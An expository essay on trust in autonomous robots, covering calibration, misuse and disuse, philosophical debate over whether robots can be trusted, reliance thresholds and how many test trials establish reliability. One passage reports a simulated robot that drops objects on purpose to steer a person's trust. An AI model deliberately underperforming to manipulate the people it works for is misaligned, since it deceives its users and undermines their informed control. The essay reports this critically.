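# Trust in autonomous robots: when reliance is justified and how a deployment can earn public and legal acceptance

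## What does it mean to trust a robot appropriately?

An autonomous robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions for a time without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, carts that carry linen through hospitals, and experimental arms that help disabled people eat. Anyone who deals with such a machine has to decide how far to depend on it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, have examined that decision since the 1980s, first for autopilots and control rooms and later for robots. Most of them now hold that designers should seek trust that fits what the machine can do, rather than as much trust as they can get.

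A home robot that clears the table after meals has carried several hundred plastic cups to the sink and dropped almost none. One evening there are wine glasses on the table, and nobody has tested the robot on glass, either at the factory or in the house. The owner can let it carry on or move the glasses first. Its record with plastic is some evidence that it can handle glass, since the arm, the camera and the route to the sink are the same. But glass is smoother and heavier, cameras often misread clear surfaces, and a broken wine glass leaves splinters on the floor. Judging how well the robot is likely to handle the glasses is a separate question from deciding whether to let it carry them.

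### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Robotics researchers most often use the definition of trust from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve the person's goals in a situation where the person is uncertain and could be harmed. The agent may be a human or a machine, though philosophers dispute whether an attitude towards a machine can be trust in the full sense. Trust requires both the uncertainty and the possibility of harm. The owner would not need to trust the robot if they knew the glasses would survive, or did not mind losing them.

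Reliance is the behaviour of letting the robot act or following its advice. Lee and See explain how trust and reliance connect using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this last step. A person may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes longer than doing the job by hand. Someone confident in their own skill may keep doing the job themselves whatever they think of the machine.

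*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment similar to the owner's evening. A robot arm and a person cleared three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm moved towards an object, the person could let it continue or take the object themselves. The person and the arm scored points together as follows.

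| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot drops it | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Under this scoring, people lose nothing by letting the robot try a bottle, but letting it try the glass raises their expected score only if it succeeds more than three-quarters of the time. People behaved roughly in line with these incentives. They let the arm take the bottles even when they rated their trust in it as low, and they stepped in at the glass unless their trust was higher. They relied on the robot for the bottles without trusting it, because they lost nothing if it dropped one.

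People sometimes rely on a robot even when they have reason to be wary. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues) describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but mostly did what it asked anyway. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), which covers AI systems of all kinds, includes a 1994 study of an expert system (advice software, not a robot). Information about the system helped people judge its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. The reviewers found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, and they note that researchers confuse it with appropriate reliance. This matters in practice because questionnaires measure attitudes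 and counts of interventions measure behaviour, so a designer who improves one may not improve the other.

Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the robot, and of those who make and run it, that would justify reliance in a stated situation. Lee and See sort the relevant information into *performance* (what the machine does and has done), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (what its designers meant it for). The owner's several hundred plastic cups are evidence only of performance. The owner has no performance record for glass, but could still learn about process by finding out whether the gripper measures and adjusts its own force, or about purpose by checking whether the manual lists glassware. Lee and See cite research on trust between people in which trust with a single basis was volatile and trust with several was sturdier. This seems to apply to the owner too, whose confidence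 rests only on an unbroken run and could be undone by one smashed glass.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do in the given task and conditions. Overtrust exceeds the robot's ability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of it. In the table-clearing study, the arm could handle every object, so the people who blocked it from clearing the wine glass undertrusted it.

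The home robot is a harder case. Nobody has measured how it handles glass, so nobody can yet say whether an owner who leaves it alone with the wine glasses overtrusts it. It may turn out to be excellent. Still, the owner is more confident than the evidence supports, and how much evidence should be enough is a question about justification, which calibration alone does not settle. Aroyo and colleagues also cite a definition by Wagner and colleagues on which a person overtrusts a robot by misjudging risk, which includes the size of the loss as well as the chance of it. An owner could estimate the robot's drop rate perfectly and still overtrust it by forgetting that broken glass could injure a child who will be crawling across the kitchen floor in the morning.

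A person and a robot can do better as a team when the person trusts the robot less. Chen and colleagues simulated a version of their task in which the arm would drop the glass nine times in ten. They compared a robot that acted to maximise trust with one that acted to maximise the team's score. The score-maximising robot first went for the fish can, to see whether the person would step in. If the person did not, it fumbled bottles on purpose so that the person would take over at the glass. It averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for the trust-maximising robot. The difference is small and comes from a model of human behaviour, not from live participants, and few owners would want a robot that drops things on purpose.

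Calibration concerns a person's overall level of trust, which can be right even when they misjudge particular tasks. Suppose tests eventually show that the home robot succeeds with 98 in 100 plastic cups and 72 in 100 wine glasses. If cups and glasses are equally common, an owner who expects 85 successes in 100 with anything on the table is right on average, but trusts the robot too little with cups and too much with glasses. Lee and See add two refinements that account for this kind of error.

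*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of ability. An owner who realises that glass is harder for the robot, but lowers their expectation only from 86 to 84, has moved in the right direction but has poor resolution, because a large difference in the robot's ability has produced only a small difference in trust.

*Specificity* is whether trust attaches to the right part of the robot and the right moment. With high functional specificity, the owner separately judges how well the robot grasps objects, steers around chairs and recognises rubbish. With high temporal specificity, the owner's trust also changes with circumstances, so they trust the robot less with the same cup when the lights are low or the cup is wet. For robots that leave a fixed workplace, temporal specificity is probably harder to achieve than functional specificity, because their ability can change with the weather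 or the crowd without any change in their appearance.

### To do what, where, and for whom?

If trust should vary this much with task and moment, then "how much do you trust robots?" is a poor question. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) collected data on this problem in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*. They showed 32 people a robot performing household tasks, which involved either picking up objects, including a plastic cup and a glass cup, or moving around a room. Each person saw two successful demonstrations or two failures, and rated on a seven-point scale how far they trusted the robot to do other tasks. They also filled in a standard questionnaire about trust in the robot as a whole.

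General trust predicted trust in a particular task very well when that task resembled what the person had just watched, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.94, but the correlation fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 for a different kind of task. Squaring these correlations shows that the general score accounts for nearly nine tenths of the variation in the first case and roughly a quarter to a third in the second. A manufacturer that reported only the general score would have little idea whether people who had watched its robot pick up a bottle would let it follow them down a corridor.

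The participants also sensibly took difficulty into account. In a parallel experiment with a simulated self-driving car, people who had seen it succeed at a hard manoeuvre extended most of their trust to easier ones, with an average gap in trust of 1.25 points. People who had seen it succeed at an easy manoeuvre were more reluctant to trust it with harder ones, and the average gap was 2.43 points. Since people generally rated the glass cup as harder than the plastic one, most owners would presumably hesitate to trust a robot with the wine glasses without any prompting.

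Soh and colleagues, however, scripted the successes and failures in advance, so they learned that people's trust followed perceived similarity, but not whether that trust was correct. One participant trusted the robot with a can of chips because its shape was similar to a soda bottle's. Shape is a reasonable guide to whether a human hand can hold something, but whether it is a good guide for a given gripper depends on facts about friction and sensing that the person watching usually does not know.

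A survey score has the same problem on a larger scale, because it means nothing until someone compares it with what the machine can do. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, surveyed 938 people about police facial recognition and biometric payment, neither of which involves a robot. They propose treating the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning of overtrust, and moderate-to-high trust as healthy. The warning is useful, but the healthy range can't apply to every machine, since even moderate trust is far too much for a robot that drops most glasses. Beltrão and colleagues themselves insist that users of the scale interpret it in context.

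Whether to trust a robot depends on what it will do, where, and for whom. Together these define a *use case*, which is a specific robot doing a specific job for specific people in a specific setting. The setting includes the robot's *operating conditions*, meaning the places, tasks, weather, people and other circumstances for which its makers designed and tested it. Engineers of self-driving cars call these the operational design domain. The people served matter even when the robot stays the same. If it breaks things equally often around a toddler and an adult in shoes, the broken pieces are more dangerous to the toddler.

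### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the ways reliance can go wrong. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. A common cause of disuse is false alarms, which people learn to ignore. They occur because designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the real event is.

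Overtrust tends to produce misuse, and undertrust tends to produce disuse. Lee and See give examples of both from earlier automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. But misuse can occur without overtrust, and disuse without undertrust, because reliance depends on more than trust. A nurse with too many patients may misuse a delivery robot by leaving it unwatched despite having little trust in it, and lowering the nurse's trust would not solve the problem.

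Parasuraman and Riley use *abuse* to describe designers automating functions, and managers installing the result, without due regard for the effect on human performance. People are then left to do whatever the machine doesn't. If a care home buys six lifting robots, halves the night staff and asks the one remaining carer to watch six video feeds, it is abusing automation even if every robot works as advertised, and it makes misuse by the carer almost inevitable. The category matters because people reporting on an accident naturally focus on the last person who could have prevented it.

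### What supervision does to the supervisor

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why someone in the carer's position would struggle. She wrote about process plants and flight decks, where engineers automated normal operation and left a person to watch for trouble and take over. She argued that this arrangement erodes the abilities the person needs to do that job.

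People who supervise a machine lose their manual skill first. After months of watching, an experienced operator becomes, in effect, an inexperienced one, and has to take over just when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Their knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A supervisor responding to an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

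The last and perhaps worst problem is attention. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argued that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" where engineers installed the computer because it decides better than the person does, since the person then has no good basis for overruling it.

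Bainbridge's evidence comes from control rooms, but her reasoning also applies to anyone who watches a competent robot, such as the driver of a self-steering car. It complicates the advice to match trust to reliability, because a robot that rarely fails deserves a good deal of trust, yet a supervisor who trusts it will be less ready when it does fail. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training people. She also recommended regular practice by hand or in a simulator, machines that fail obviously rather than gradually, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. The supervisor's lost skill matters much more in a car in the fast lane, which can't simply stop as the table-clearing robot can.

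### The people involved

The owner, the nurse and the driver have different relationships with their robots, so trusting appropriately requires something different from each of them. A *user* is the person the robot works for. A *supervisor* watches one or more robots and steps in when needed. (Bainbridge's "operators" are supervisors in this sense.) An *operator* is the person or company that runs the robot and decides where and when it works. A *regulator* is a public body that decides whether the robot may work there.

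A *bystander* shares a space with a robot they did not choose, such as a guest's child on the kitchen floor or a cyclist beside a driverless taxi. Scholtz and Bahrami (2003), in *Human-Robot Interaction*, treated the bystander's role as distinct enough to need its own evaluation method. Unlike a user, who can read the manual, watch the robot for a month and switch it off, a bystander usually has to judge the robot on sight, and bears some of the risk whatever they conclude.

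An owner can learn how far to trust a robot by using it for a long time, but bystanders and regulators cannot, so we also need two broader notions of trust. We use the following working definitions. *Social trust* is the public's willingness to accept a use case, and the public includes people who never chose to deal with the robot. *Legal trust* is a legal system's willingness to permit a use case based on the evidence, with someone answerable for harm.

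## Can a robot be trusted, or only relied on?

Under Lee and See's definition, a person can trust a machine, because trust requires only an attitude, some uncertainty and a chance of harm. Many philosophers think trust requires more. They hold that people can rely on a robot, wisely or foolishly, but can trust only someone who could care about them or owe them something. Part of this dispute is about the word "trust", which roboticists can keep using as they like. The rest is about what a person should check before depending on a robot, and who has wronged them if it fails.

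In an invented case, a woman of 84 lives alone with a care robot that her daughter rents from a company. The robot fetches things, reminds her to take her tablets and is supposed to ring a call centre if she falls. One night she falls in the bathroom. The robot rolls to the door and points its camera at her, but makes no call. She lies on the tiles until her daughter arrives at nine the next morning. Did the robot betray her trust, or did a device she relied on break down?

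### Betrayal and disappointment

The terms of the dispute come largely from the philosopher Annette Baier. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she argued that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means relying on their goodwill. Suppose someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there because they count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They rely on other people's fear of the guards, but no longer trust those people. A customer may also combine the two attitudes, relying on the shopkeeper's interest in profit and trusting him to want his customers unharmed.

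Someone who merely relies on another person can be disappointed but not betrayed, because betrayal requires trust. Baier gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down.

As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepting vulnerability to another's "possible but not expected ill will", or lack of goodwill. She adds that we usually trust someone *with* something and give them some discretion in looking after it. That discretion has limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, even if he meant well.

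The care robot fits part of this account well. The daughter has entrusted it with her mother's safety, and its software has discretion over what counts as a fall and when to ring. The part about goodwill fits badly, because if a robot has no goodwill towards anyone, the daughter should have known from the start that it would have none towards her or her mother.

### The argument that robots cannot be trusted

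*In AI We Trust*, by the philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), develops this thought into a full argument. It argues against a European Commission expert group that had called for "trustworthy AI" and counted the technology itself among the things people should be able to trust. The paper is about AI in general, but its examples include self-driving cars and robots in nursing homes. Its argument runs roughly as follows.

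1. A person who trusts someone to do something is confident that they will do it, believes they are able to, and is vulnerable if they don't.
2. All of that is also true of reliance. Trust requires in addition that the other party could betray the person, and that the person expects them to act from goodwill or from a sense of obligation.
3. Only a being with feelings can act from goodwill, because the thought that someone is counting on it has to move it.
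4. Only a being that understands an obligation, and can take the blame for breaking it, can act from a sense of obligation.
5. AI systems have no feelings and cannot bear responsibility.
6. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Ryan supports the second step with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Staff who know this can predict his behaviour, but he cannot betray them, because they never trusted him. Ryan supports the fifth step with Herman Tavani's story of a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light on the way to hospital. Tavani admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no alternative.

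The fall in the bathroom gives Ryan's argument a good deal of support. If a towel hid the woman's outline from the camera in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, she had terrible luck, but nobody betrayed her. But if the company had grown tired of paying for false alarms and made the robot slower to ring without telling its customers, it wronged her. The robot did the same thing in both cases, so whatever makes the second a betrayal must lie outside the robot.

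The argument is weaker where it depends on feelings. Ryan accepts that people can trust organisations, and a company has no feelings apart from those of its staff. Some philosophers also deny that trustworthiness depends on motive at all. For Katherine Hawley, being trustworthy means living up to one's commitments, and Kelsall (2022) defends such accounts against the charge that they cannot distinguish trustworthiness from mere reliability. But even if trustworthiness does not require goodwill, there is still little reason to call the care robot trustworthy, because the company, not the robot, made the commitment that someone would get a call.

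Whether a robot can be trusted, then, seems to depend mostly on whether it can be held responsible. A company can explain itself, pay compensation and change its policy, whereas a robot can play a recorded apology but has nothing to lose. Ryan limited his argument to AI built for specific tasks and set aside more general systems as speculative. That limit looks dated now that some robots run on general-purpose models, but being able to do more things does not in itself make a robot responsible for any of them.

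### "It was supposed to call"

If people can't trust a robot, perhaps they are always trusting its makers instead. Pitt (2010), in *It's not about technology*, argues that questions about trusting technology come down to trusting particular people to do particular things. The philosopher Philip Nickel (2011) disagrees in *Trust in Technological Systems*. When he turns the key in his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire, and Honda's employees do not fire it. If people can trust something only to do what they could rely on it to do, then he trusts the car itself to start. The woman on the bathroom floor is in the same position, since no employee of the company is watching her at two in the morning.

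Nickel proposes that people trust an artefact when they are willing to risk something of value on its performance and regard that performance as both worth relying on and something they are *entitled* to. This sense of entitlement is more than a prediction that the artefact will work, and people express it when they complain that a thing was "supposed to" work. It differs from a legal or moral claim against somebody, such as a right to hold a car dealer to a deal, although it may help to justify one.

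Nickel's evidence is that people get angry with things. Someone whose prediction fails should be puzzled rather than angry, and perhaps revise the odds. A person who bets on heads has no reason to be angry with a coin that lands tails, but can reasonably be annoyed with a coin that a vending machine won't register. Suppose the brochure had told the woman that the robot misses two falls in a hundred. Nickel's account can explain why she would still say that the robot was supposed to call, even though her night on the floor would be consistent with that figure.

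Ryan could accept all this and still not call it trust, because anger at a machine is not a sense of betrayal. Nickel sets out to show that the attitude exists and makes sense, not that it is legitimate in the deepest sense. Much of the remaining disagreement does seem to be about what to call trust. But Nickel also explains what the user may expect of the robot itself, which someone who looks only at the makers could easily miss.

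He also warns against inferring trust from use. People who cannot avoid a system may only be putting up with it. He discusses an electronic voting system in the United Arab Emirates, where a researcher had suggested that the absence of recount requests was perhaps the clearest sign that voters trusted it. If the local council had replaced the woman's night visits with the robot, we could infer very little about whether she trusted it from her two years of living with it.

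### Trust that nobody decided on

Other philosophers start from relationships rather than the machine's properties. Mark Coeckelbergh argues that people seldom choose to trust those they live among, because trust comes with their existing social relations. Ryan quotes Coeckelbergh's claim that machines that do not meet the usual criteria for trust can still support "virtual" or "quasi" trust, insofar as they appear to people as social others.

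This probably describes how the woman came to trust her robot. It said good morning every day and asked how she had slept. At some point she stopped wearing her alarm pendant, without ever deciding that the robot had made it unnecessary. When the robot stood silent in the doorway, she may well have felt abandoned by someone she knew.

Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced because it can deceive people about what the machine can do and obscure the responsibility of the company behind it. Coeckelbergh does not deny that people should also judge a robot by whether it does its job. Still, the case shows the danger of giving appearance much weight. The voice that won the woman over is separate from the software that detects falls, so a designer can quickly improve the voice without making the robot any less likely to miss a fall.

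Hannibal (2022), in *The Trust-Vulnerability Relation*, treats the truster's vulnerability as a precondition of trust. She regards trust as an event that arises between a person and a robot at a particular place and time. On this view, the woman's trust when she asks for a glass of water is a poor guide to her trust on the bathroom floor, where far more depends on the robot.

Hannibal had to give up an experiment with a physical robot because of the pandemic, and studied vulnerability online instead. In the scenarios, a robot helped participants shop for clothes and committed a subtle breach of trust involving money, privacy or transparency. Participants felt vulnerable, and the feeling correlated with their trust ratings. In a follow-up on the privacy breach, however, vulnerability correlated only slightly with whether participants would consider dealing with the robot again. Those who trusted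 the robot anyway expected it to be useful or entertaining.

A clothes shop is a very different setting from a bathroom floor, but the result suggests that people who feel exposed do not necessarily keep their distance from a robot. It does not show whether their attitude is trust in Baier's sense, because vulnerability alone is not enough for trust. Ryan counts vulnerability among the conditions that AI meets, and pedestrians are vulnerable to icy pavements without trusting them.

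### Competence and character

Many people are willing to describe robots in moral terms, whatever philosophers conclude. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman built a questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, that measures two kinds of trust. *Competence trust*, which they call performance trust, is confidence that a robot is reliable and capable. *Moral trust* is confidence that it is, for example, ethical, sincere or benevolent. Respondents can also answer that a word does not fit the robot, so someone who thinks sincerity does not apply to robots does not have to give it a low score.

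The separation is useful because the woman might have rated her robot as very kind but only fairly reliable, and an average would hide the reliability rating, which was the one that mattered on the night. But a high rating for kindness is hard to interpret. She might believe that the robot cares about her, that the company is decent, or only that the robot has a gentle manner. None of these beliefs would show that the robot has any goodwill.

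*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people distinguish what a robot can do from what it is trying to do. In the study, 400 people recruited online played a game with a simulated drone, which first searched for targets and then made maps and fought fires. In each round, the player could let the drone choose between two locations or give up points to steer it. The researchers told half the players that the other party was a human, although the same software made the choices for everyone.

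The drone came in four versions, combining high or low capability with high or low risk tolerance. The more capable versions succeeded in every search in clear weather and about two-thirds of searches in a thunderstorm. The less capable versions succeeded in two-thirds of searches in clear weather and none in rain or storms.

Xie and colleagues used "intention" to mean the drone's appetite for risk. They valued an outcome of *x* points at (1 − e^(−αx))/α, and the drone picked the location with the higher expected value. With α set to −0.2, it would prefer a two-in-three chance of seven points to a certain five, even though the gamble yields fewer than five on average. With α set to 0.8, it would take the certain five.

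Depending on the version, 53% to 70% of the players who knew they were dealing with a robot picked the right description of their drone from four options. Their beliefs about its capability and intention both predicted how much they trusted it. Players also carried the two beliefs over to new tasks separately. Their ratings of its capability changed less when the drone moved to mapping, which needed the same skill at taking photographs in bad weather, than when it moved to fighting fires. Firefighting again involved a choice about risk, and ratings of the drone's willingness to take risks changed less there than in mapping.

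A model that included capability and intention as well as overall trust was a better guide to whether players let the drone decide than overall trust alone. It also mattered a great deal whether the player and the drone seemed to share an attitude to risk. Players who liked risk delegated more to a drone they considered daring, while cautious players delegated less to it. Players who believed they had a human partner reported more trust, but they did not hand over control significantly more often.

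Xie and colleagues conclude that trust in robots resembles trust in people, in that both involve capability and intention. The resemblance is real but limited, because the drone's "intention" was only an appetite for risk, a number the researchers had set, which is different from goodwill. The care robot has a similar number in its software, which determines how many false alarms it will risk to avoid missing a fall. The woman has good reason to care about that number, and to find out about it she needs to learn about the people who chose it.

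### Evidence about the robot and evidence about its makers

If only people and institutions can be trusted in the full sense, then evidence meant to justify trust in a robot must also cover who makes it, who runs it and who answers for it. Two companies might rent out identical care robots, each of which detects 97 of 100 staged falls. One company tells customers before changing the threshold at which the robot calls for help, while the other changes it by remote update without telling them. The test results give equal grounds for relying on either robot today, but not next month, because the second company may have changed its robot by then.

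This holds even for someone who thinks all talk of trusting robots is confused, because the companies' conduct helps predict what the robots will do. But evidence about the company cannot replace evidence about the robot, because an honest firm may rent out a robot that can't recognise a person under a towel.

In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel describes engineers as "standing behind" the artefacts that people rely on directly. His earlier chapter suggests two kinds of evidence that a user can understand without statistics. One is evidence that the maker will face an effective sanction if the product fails. In the woman's case, that would depend partly on who is liable for a missed call. The other is evidence that independent parties who share the user's values have staked their reputations on the product.

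Nickel also considers why reasons for trust should matter if the product is good. One answer is that trust without sound reasons is brittle, much like the trust Lee and See describe as resting on a single basis. The other is that, out of respect, people making an important decision should have the chance to base it on relevant information.

By Baier's standard, however, a company that performs well because it fears sanctions is only reliable, like the sexist employer. Evidence of goodwill would have to come from occasions when the company acted decently against its own interests, such as by warning customers about a fault that nobody outside the company had noticed. Such evidence is rarer, and a regulator would be unwise to wait for it. Sanctions and inspections give people grounds to rely on a company even if they have no reason to trust it.

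The aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust as such. Ryan quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observed in 2002 that deceivers can attract trust and trustworthy people can be denied it, so misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust are both common. Anything that raises trust across the board reduces misplaced mistrust but increases misplaced trust. For example, a friendlier voice would win customers for both of the rental companies, while a public log of every change to the threshold would help only the company that has nothing to hide.

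## How can a person tell whether relying on a robot is justified?

Customers who know exactly how often a robot succeeds still have to decide whether that is often enough, which depends on how much harm a failure would do. A robot that drops one object in twenty may be acceptable for plastic cups but not for an heirloom vase. Simple arithmetic shows how reliable a robot must be for a given task.

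### A threshold for reliance

Suppose a robot succeeds at a task with probability *p*. Success is worth *B* to the owner, failure costs *L*, and leaving the task undone is worth nothing. On average, letting the robot work alone is then worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is above zero when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

The success rate a robot needs depends only on the ratio of the loss from a failure to the benefit from a success. If the two are equal, the robot must succeed more than half the time. If the loss is three times the benefit, the threshold rises to three-quarters, as it was for the wine glass in Chen and colleagues' table-clearing experiment.

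Say the home robot succeeds 95% of the time with everything it picks up, and the owner gains 5 points for each object it clears. If it drops a cup and spills the contents on the rug, the owner loses 15 points. The threshold success rate is then 15/20, or 0.75, so the owner should let the robot carry on. If it breaks a vase, the owner loses 495 points. The threshold for the vase is 495/500, or 0.99, so a 95% success rate is no longer good enough.

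The owner could also stand by and stop the robot when something looks wrong. Suppose the time and attention this takes are worth 2 points, the owner catches 98% of failures before they do harm, and a caught failure counts as 0 points. The vase task is then worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 0.02 × 495 − 2, or about 2.3 points.

| Average value per object | Robot alone | Robot supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Cup (*L* = 15) | 4.0 | 2.7 |
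| Vase (*L* = 495) | −20.0 | 2.3 |

Supervision makes it reasonable to rely on the robot with the vase, but it wastes effort on the cups. It is worthwhile only when the losses it prevents outweigh the effort it takes, which with these numbers means for objects whose loss would be worth more than about 41 points.

However, if the owner catches fewer than about 89% of failures, the supervised vase task is worth less than nothing, and Bainbridge's work gives good reason to doubt that anyone stays that alert for long. The owner also has to spot a bad grip before the robot lifts, because an object that slips from the gripper at table height reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. If moving the vase by hand also takes 2 points of effort and the owner never drops it, doing so is worth 3 points, which is more than supervising the robot is worth.

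Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, hold that a robot that needs continuous monitoring is not trustworthy, even if it is safe and capable. That seems right for the vase. The owner can justifiably use the robot there, but they are relying mostly on their own monitoring.

### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that the robot either succeeds or fails, with the same known probability each time, and that the owner can measure every gain and loss on one scale. It also assumes that the owner cares only about the average result and would otherwise leave the job undone. Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If the owner would otherwise clear the table by hand, at a net value of *h*, the threshold becomes (*L* + *h*) / (*L* + *B*). With *h* at 3 points, the robot needs to succeed with 90% of cups rather than 75%, and it still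 meets that threshold. A cautious owner can enter a larger loss.

Harm to people who never agreed to the risk is harder to fit into this rule. The owner could enter an injury to a guest's crawling child as a very large *L*, but the rule would still allow the risk if the owner valued a clear table highly enough, even though the child gets nothing from it. Owners may risk their own vases for convenience, but they need a better reason to risk injuring someone else.

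The same issue arises on a larger scale with driverless cars. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an engineers' mailing list, mentions a proposal to adopt them quickly, before anyone can prove them safe enough, so that roads become much safer sooner. He points out that this raises an ethical question about transferring risk between present and future users. Even if total deaths fell, the people hurt in the early years would be different from those saved later.

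An average is a good guide when a decision recurs often and the person can absorb each loss. Over a thousand cups, the owner comes out well ahead despite fifty spills. Averaging works less well when harm is irreversible, because no number of cleared tables makes up for a lost eye. It is more sensible to first set a ceiling on the chance of such an injury, and to use the rule only for choices that stay below it. Pagliarani and colleagues similarly define safety as keeping physical risk within limits set for the particular task and user. They add that a robot can put off an irreversible action while it gathers information. For example, it might test its grip on the vase before lifting it.

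The most common problem is that nobody knows *p*. The robot could report its own chance of success. Such a report is one example of what Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, calls an "assurance", meaning any property or behaviour of a machine that affects a user's trust. But a reported 95% is useful only if the robot succeeds about 95 times in 100 when it reports that figure, so someone has to count its successes to check.

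### How little a short test proves

Suppose the owner buys five cheap wine glasses and has the robot carry them to the sink, and it breaks one. Its success rate in this test is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, runs from about 28% to just over 99%. A robot with a true rate of 28% would still carry at least four of the five safely in about one in forty such tests. The test shows that the robot can carry glasses but sometimes breaks them, and it is too small to show whether the robot meets a threshold of 0.75.

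An unbroken run of successes is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. A robot that fails on average once in 100 attempts has a 37% chance of completing 100 attempts without a failure. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves more generally that if a car has a small probability of crashing in each trial, a test with enough trials to produce one crash on average will often fail to distinguish it from a car that never crashes.

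To support a claim that a robot's failure rate is below some limit, the tester needs enough clean runs, meaning runs without a failure, that a robot at the limit would have less than a 5% chance of producing them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean runs as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. After 20 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, and after 50, 5.8%. For cups, where the owner can tolerate one failure in four, 11 clean runs are enough. For the vase, where the limit is one in 100, the owner needs 299 clean runs, or about 470 runs in total if there is a single breakage.

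Researchers seldom run tests of this length either. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of work on robot hands, found 89 papers that reported experiments on a real robot, 19 of which did not state the number of trials. Among papers that gave a number for each task or condition, the most common number was ten. Ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as 72%, according to a table of intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that it takes about 100 trials to measure a success rate to within ten percentage points either way.

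A percentage without a count is therefore close to meaningless. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares two control programs on a pancake-making task, one of which succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and the other in 11 of 17. That is 83% against 65%, yet there is still an 11% chance that the lower-scoring program is the better one. The definition of success matters too. As *Physical AI* notes, 90% with retries is not the same as 90% at the first attempt, and a robot gets only one attempt at a vase. (How ordinary people interpret such figures is a separate matter, discussed later.)

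### Hundreds of millions of miles

Robots need much more testing when their failures are rare and terrible. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driverless cars would need in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate, as in the 3/*n* rule, gives 275 million miles, the distance that driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

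Real cars will have some crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars must drive to estimate their failure rate to within 20%, and how far they must drive to show that they are safer than human drivers if they really are 20% safer. The last calculation allows a one-in-five chance of missing the improvement.

| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
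| To show the rate is no worse than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate equal to human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show an improvement of 20% | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. As the cars improve, their failures become rarer and take longer to measure. The human death rate used as the benchmark has also fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other evidence, such as simulation and pilot studies.

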